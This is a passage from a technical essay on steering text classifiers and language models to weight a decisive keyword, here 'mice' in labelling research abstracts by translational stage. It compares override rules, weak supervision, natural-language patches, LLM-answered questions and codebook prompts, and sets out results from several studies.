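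CURE makes explicit the choice of whether a concept should lose, keep or gain influence. Kocak and colleagues argue that a concept should keep or even gain influence when its link with the label matches human intent, and give the example of humour, which tends to accompany positive film reviews. The species studied would be a much clearer case, since the checklist makes it part of the definition of T0. But someone has to recognise this and choose the right setting. Strengthening the concept "animals" could also give more weight to passing mentions of animals, unless the concept labels distinguish a study's subjects from its background.

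The best evidence on meaningful words comes from experiments in which Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. Unlike the neutral words they planted in other experiments, such as "moon" and "pine", these names may have carried associations from pretraining. The table shows how many points accuracy fell on each kind of review when it contained the name usually inserted into the other kind.

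| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A mild penalty reduced the influence of the names and slightly raised overall accuracy. The strongest penalty reversed the effect on positive reviews, so Adam Sandler's name made the classifier more accurate on them. The average loss was still the lowest in the table, at 4.9 points, because the two errors partly cancelled out. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the penalty must be carefully calibrated to get meaningful features.

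An actor's name is a shortcut, so this experiment does not show what would happen to a word that should decide the label. The risk is probably greater for "mice", because reducing its influence would remove correct evidence. Choosing λ by average accuracy could hide that loss. It would be safer to choose λ using separate scores for mouse studies that read like trials and for trials that mention earlier work in mice, since a penalty that raises one score may lower the other.

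## Writing the rule into the system

Even if the training data or the objective changes, training still determines how much weight the classifier gives "mice". People who already know the rule can instead write it into the system as a pattern that overrules the classifier, an extra input, a source of labels or an instruction to a language model.

### Letting a pattern overrule the classifier

The simplest version runs the classifier, then searches the abstract for "mice" and changes the answer to T0 if the word is there. This would have corrected A2. If n abstracts contain the word, and the rule labels a fraction r of them correctly while the classifier labels a fraction m correctly, the override changes the number of correct answers by n(r − m).

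In an invented set of 60 abstracts that contain "mice", 54 are T0 and six are trials that cite earlier animal work, so the rule is right on 90% of them.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| T0 abstracts it gets right | 45 of 54 | 51 of 54 |
| Other abstracts it gets right | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total right before the override | 48 | 56 |
| Errors the override corrects | 9 | 3 |
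| Errors the override introduces | 3 | 5 |
| Total right afterwards | 54 | 54 |

The same rule helps the weaker classifier and harms the stronger one. It changes an answer only where it disagrees with the classifier, and it is right in only three of its eight disagreements with the stronger one. A precision of 90% over all 60 abstracts is therefore a poor guide to whether the override helps. Reading the eight disputed abstracts would take a few minutes and settle the question. Such a rule can correct little in fine-tuned classifiers that already find more than nine in ten rodent studies.

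*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) tested overrides of this kind on Yelp reviews. One rule labelled a review negative if it gave one or two stars. It also applied to "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent", and accuracy fell slightly. Another set of rules replaced slang with plain words, such as "bomb" with "good". These rules improved accuracy on reviews with slang but caused errors in eight of 67 test sentences that used the same words in their ordinary sense, all of which the original model had classified correctly.

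A narrower pattern, such as "mice" in a sentence that starts with "We", would avoid some false matches but would also miss some real mouse studies. No pattern of this sort would be enough for "meta-analysis", because the stage depends on what the analysis pooled.

### A separate input for the keyword

A less drastic option gives the classifier a flag k next to the document vector v. The flag is 1 if the abstract contains "mice" and 0 otherwise, and the score becomes

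z = w·v + a·k + b

where a is the weight of the flag. Averaging doesn't dilute the flag, so a single mention adds a to the score whether the text has 25 words or 2,500. During training, the flag's weight also receives the whole correction instead of 1/265 of it.

But the flag does not solve the redundancy problem. In the invented set of 100 abstracts, "mice" already had its own input, and training still gave it a weight of only 0.4, compared with 4.6 for the general vocabulary.

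Someone could set the weight by hand instead. With a = 5 and the vocabulary unchanged, a new mouse study that reads like clinical research would score 5 − 4.6 = 0.4, a probability of 0.60. But a trial in patients that mentions earlier work in mice would get the same score, because the flag records only that the word is present. Brockmeier and colleagues used a version of this idea for abstract screening, adding bags of words that also record each word's role, and these raised the average saving modestly.

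### Rules that label the training data

Weak supervision uses rules one step earlier, to label the training data. People write several rules that each suggest a label or abstain, run them over a large collection of unlabelled texts, and train a classifier on the resulting labels. If the rules' errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, multiplying the odds implied by each rule gives the combined odds of a label.

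Suppose a rule for "mice" points to T0 and is right 90% of the time, so it gives odds of nine to one for T0. The rules for "placebo", "randomised" and "well tolerated" each point away from T0 and are right 75% of the time, so each gives odds of three to one against it. The table shows the odds for an abstract that contains all four terms.

| Rules applied | Odds for T0 | Probability of T0 |
|---|---|---|
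| "Mice" | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| And "placebo" | 3 : 1 | 0.75 |
| And "randomised" | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| And "well tolerated" | 1 : 3 | 0.25 |

The surrounding vocabulary outweighs the decisive word, much as it does in an average. The calculation is also wrong because the three trial terms tend to occur together, so the formula counts nearly the same evidence three times. The easiest fix is to give the "mice" rule precedence over the others.

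Weak supervision is attractive because it can provide many training examples. Each training set in the 2017 study had about 430 abstracts, while the researchers had 10.5 million unlabelled ones from MEDLINE. If one mouse study in a hundred reads like clinical research, 10,000 mouse studies would include about 100 such counterexamples, while a small collection may have none.

But the same rule would wrongly apply the label T0 to every trial that cites earlier mouse work. Because these errors all affect the same kind of abstract, they would not partly cancel out in a large collection as random errors do, and training on more data would only reinforce them. Menke, Ming and colleagues' classifier learned an old PubMed convention about trial protocols in the same way.

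A language model can supply the labels in place of hand-written rules. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) cites a comparison by Pangakis and Wolken on 14 classification tasks from published social science articles, in which ordinary classifiers trained on a language model's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. That is encouraging for average performance, but a classifier trained this way will tend to reproduce any mistakes the language model makes about whose mice an abstract refers to.

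### Corrections in plain language

Murty and colleagues looked for a correction that is as easy to write as a pattern but applies only where it should. A developer writes a "patch" of the form "if condition, then consequence", for example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of the model, the gate, estimates the probability g that the condition holds for a text. Another part predicts the label from the text and the consequence together. The final probability mixes this prediction with the original one:

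p_new = g · p_patch + (1 − g) · p_old

The patch "If the subjects of the study are mice, then the label is T0" names the label in its consequence, so p_patch is 1. For an abstract like A2, with a gate of 0.90, the patch raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91. For a trial that only cites mouse work, with a gate of 0.20, it raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.22. A pattern override is the special case in which the gate is 1 whenever the word occurs and 0 otherwise.

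The model has to learn how to use patches before anyone writes a real one. Murty and colleagues first trained T5, a pretrained transformer, on the ordinary task. They then trained it on artificial sentences made from templates, paired with patches that did or did not apply. Many sentences contained invented words such as "wug", which meant something good in one example and something bad in another, so the model could learn the meaning only from the patch. Without this technique, accuracy on sentences that required information from the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%. Once the model has been trained to use patches, developers can add or remove them without retraining it.

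The next table compares four versions of the model. The last row gives the F1 score for recognising from a text whether two people are or were married, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original model | Pattern rules | Patch pasted in front of the text | Trained to use patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang | 89.1 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
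| The slang words in their ordinary sense | 100 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100 |
| Married couples | 65.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

Only the trained version improves accuracy on slang without reducing accuracy on the ordinary sense of the same words. Matching the patches on star reviews and married couples took more than 100 labelled examples. On slang, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on the ordinary sense then fell.

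In the results on married couples, however, the chosen patch's condition held in only 43% of the texts where the seven patches changed the answer. Used alone, six of the seven lowered the F1 score. They worked in combination because the gate usually gave the most suitable patch the highest probability, even though its probabilities were often too high. A single patch about mice would have no other patches to be ranked against, so a gate with inflated probabilities would apply it to trials that merely mention mice.

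The system can also apply only one patch to each text, and when developers write the templates, they have to foresee the kinds of patches they will need. T5 is old, and a current language model would probably make better use of a patch pasted into its prompt.

### Simple questions as inputs

A language model can also read the text while a small classifier makes the decision. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Reducing Workload for Title and Abstract Screening in Medical Systematic Reviews*, Salonico (2026) tested this on 5,747 papers found for reviews on schizophrenia. Reviewers had included 532 of them (9.3%).

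Salonico and a medical expert wrote 29 questions. Seventeen concern reasons to include a paper, such as whether it describes a randomised trial, and twelve concern reasons to exclude it, such as whether it is purely an animal study or is a systematic review or meta-analysis. GPT-5-mini answered each question yes, no or unsure from the title and abstract alone. The answers became a row of 29 ones and zeros, and a random forest learned from labelled papers how to combine them.

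The thesis compares this with two alternatives. One trains a classifier on embeddings of the abstracts, and the other gives a language model the inclusion and exclusion criteria and asks it whether to include each paper. Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that a method excludes.

| Method | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embedding and support vector machine, tuned for 95% recall | 95% | 85% |
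| GPT-5-mini decides directly | 78% | 97% |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model, decides directly | 91% | 96% |
| 29 answers and random forest, default settings | 81% | 97% |
| 29 answers and random forest, tuned settings | 92% | 94% |
| 29 answers and random forest, with artificial examples of relevant papers | 95.3% | 95% |

At a recall of 95%, the question method lets reviewers skip more irrelevant papers than the embedding method does. For every 1,000 papers, they would have to check about 130 instead of about 220. Raising the embedding method's recall to 99% would reduce its specificity to 57%.

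The questions explain only part of the improvement. With default settings, the forest using GPT-5-mini's answers did only slightly better than GPT-5-mini deciding directly. The larger gain came from adjusting the forest to favour recall, which is harder with a model that outputs only yes, no or uncertain. The forest also needed thousands of labelled papers, while the direct method needed none.

The lead over MedGemma is small in absolute terms. The best version missed five of the 106 relevant papers in the test set, a recall of 95.3%, while MedGemma missed ten. With so few relevant papers, the best version's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Salonico did not compare these methods with a bag of words or a keyword filter, so it's unclear how much a language model adds on questions as simple as whether a study used animals.

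Salonico counted "unsure" answers, about 6% of the total, as yes to avoid losing relevant papers. This choice is questionable because, although it makes sense for "Is this a randomised trial?", a yes to "Is this an animal study?" is a reason to exclude the paper. The forest can partly compensate because it learns what each answer predicts, but it can't distinguish a confident yes from an uncertain one.

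The coders' checklist already contains the questions for translational stages. Having a language model answer all 34 for the award programme's 40,000 publications would cost about $450 at the thesis's prices. A long abstract would not dilute the answer, and the model could take into account how the abstract uses "mice". But a classifier trained on the answers could still give the animal question too little weight if other answers predicted the same labels.

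Hand-written rules for combining the answers would prevent that. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system with others on news reports about political events. The task is to identify what one named party does to another, and a keyword is rarely enough. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as a concession.

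In the hand-built system, a language model estimates whether short statements derived from the coding rules follow from the report, and a decision tree uses the results to assign one of 15 categories. Its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.824. Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.633 when their prompts contained the detailed rules, and an older system based on dictionaries and patterns scored 0.463. The comparison may favor the tree, since the same earlier paper introduced both the tree and the benchmark. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a small model can judge simple statements much better than it can apply a long set of rules at once.

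### Giving a language model the whole codebook

The easiest approach is to paste the codebook, the document that defines the classes, into the prompt. This helped the four models that He and colleagues tested, whose average F1 score rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases.

In abstract screening, removing the written criteria lowered specificity. Salonico gave GPT-5-mini the criteria along with two relevant and two irrelevant papers as examples, and the model's specificity was 97%. With four examples of each kind but no criteria, it fell to 76%. MedGemma's specificity fell from 84% to 52%. The prompts also differed in the number of examples, but the extra examples are unlikely to have made the models worse at excluding papers.

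A model can benefit from a definition without following it closely, though, because the definition may only cue a meaning the model learned in pretraining. Halterman and Keith point out that this becomes a problem when a project defines a familiar word in its own way. For example, one protest dataset includes rallies in support of a person or policy, while another scheme excludes them.

They tested open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on three political codebooks, and one of their tests closely resembles the "mice" rule. They added a note to a category's definition saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly for all four combinations of original and altered definition and document. Both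 models in this test did poorly, but the test is strict, and their ordinary F1 scores were only 0.53 and 0.57, so they would have failed many cases even without the additions.

Individual errors are easier to interpret. One codebook excludes education from its welfare category, but a model assigned a sentence on education funding to welfare. In another case, a model labelled a news report "rally" because that word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. A model that matches words this way might label a trial T0 because its opening sentence mentions mice.

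### Definitions against label names

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow definitions by attaching each one to the wrong label name. For example, if the definition of a riot is attached to the label "assassination", a model that follows the definitions should label riots "assassination". The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the new definition and the percentage that matched the original label.

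| Texts | Mistral 7B: new definition | Mistral 7B: original label | Llama 70B: new definition | Llama 70B: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the US | 10.8 | 55.8 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 45.0 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

In this comparison, the larger model had ten times as many parameters but kept to the familiar label names at least as often as the smaller one. Its figures come from only 200 documents per collection and a single rearrangement. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which may follow instructions much better.

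The test also deliberately mismatches labels and definitions. A human coder who found riots defined under "assassination" might well assume a printing error. A model that ignores such a definition might still follow a sensible one, but the result shows that a good score under the normal codebook is weak evidence that the model is applying the definitions.

Small changes of wording can matter, especially for zero-shot classifiers. These are compact models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. To classify an abstract, the software turns each label into a short statement, and the model estimates which one fits. Buitrago-Garcia, Courvoisier and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type*, used two such models to sort 1,054 abstracts of rheumatology trials by whether the treatment was a drug. The table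 shows accuracy in per cent for five pairs of labels.

| Labels | DeBERTa | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Drug / non-drug | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Pharmacological / non-pharmacological treatment | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Drug intervention / non-drug intervention | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| Pharmacological treatment / other | 78.4 | 86.1 |
| Drug intervention / other | 70.3 | 85.4 |

Changing only the wording of the labels changed DeBERTa's accuracy by 18 points. BART's accuracy varied less, and it did best with different labels. A person without experience in reviewing evidence reached 85.9%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 90.8% with its best prompt. The top figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers compared the wordings on the same abstracts they used to report accuracy.

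Whatever labels they were given, both zero-shot models had trouble with procedures such as injections into a joint, where the abstract names a drug but the coders had classed the trial as non-drug. Listing all the non-drug categories did not help. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues think this is because such models cannot use detailed instructions, so they probably couldn't use a note that earlier work in mice doesn't count either.

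Names like "T0" give a model little information about the translational stages they label. A descriptive name such as "animal research" would probably make mouse studies easier to recognise, but it might lead a model to overlook the studies of cells and of human disease mechanisms that the checklist also puts in T0. Defects in the codebook can also cause errors. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) traced confusion over the category "other" in the Pakistan data to two such defects.

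The order of a codebook's entries affects the answers, although it should not. When He and colleagues reversed the entries in their detailed codebook, 21% of the answers changed, but accuracy stayed almost the same (0.619 before and 0.625 after), so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. Running each abstract through the codebook in two different orders is a simple way to find labels that a person should check.

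### Adding examples to the rules

Labelled examples in the prompt can raise accuracy considerably. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the most similar training texts for each document and added them to the codebook. On the Pakistan data, this raised Mistral's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.77. But taking the most common label among the retrieved texts, without using a language model, achieved 93% of that gain.

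This is a poor fit for abstracts like A2. Retrieval relies on embeddings, so for a mouse study that reads like population health research, it may return population health examples, all with the wrong label for that study. Deliberately choosing examples in which mice have different roles would avoid this.

Examples also have to agree with the written rules. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two definitions in the Pakistan codebook but left the labels on the examples unchanged, Mistral's F1 score under the new rules was 0.37. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions raised it to 0.74.

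Stating the reason for each label may also help. Si and colleagues tried to steer the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 towards cues it did not use by default. Adding a fixed explanation after each example, for instance that the review ended with an exclamation mark, increased the use of the intended cue by 34 points on average, compared with 24 for an instruction or for meaningful label words. None of these methods worked consistently when the model was strongly biased towards another cue.

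Fine-tuning on labelled documents brings larger improvements. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral's F1 score on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it with the codebook in every training prompt. Mishra and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuned models follow the definitions more closely. When the definitions were changed, fine-tuned models kept the original labels more often than the same models without fine-tuning, by 5 to 29 points across all six combinations of model and collection. Fine-tuning reliably increased agreement with the new definitions in only one combination, by two points.

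A fine-tuned model of this kind has mostly learned how past coders labelled texts. That is good enough as long as the rules stay the same. If the coders later decided to put all systematic reviews in T3, they would probably have to relabel the training examples as well as change that line in the prompt.
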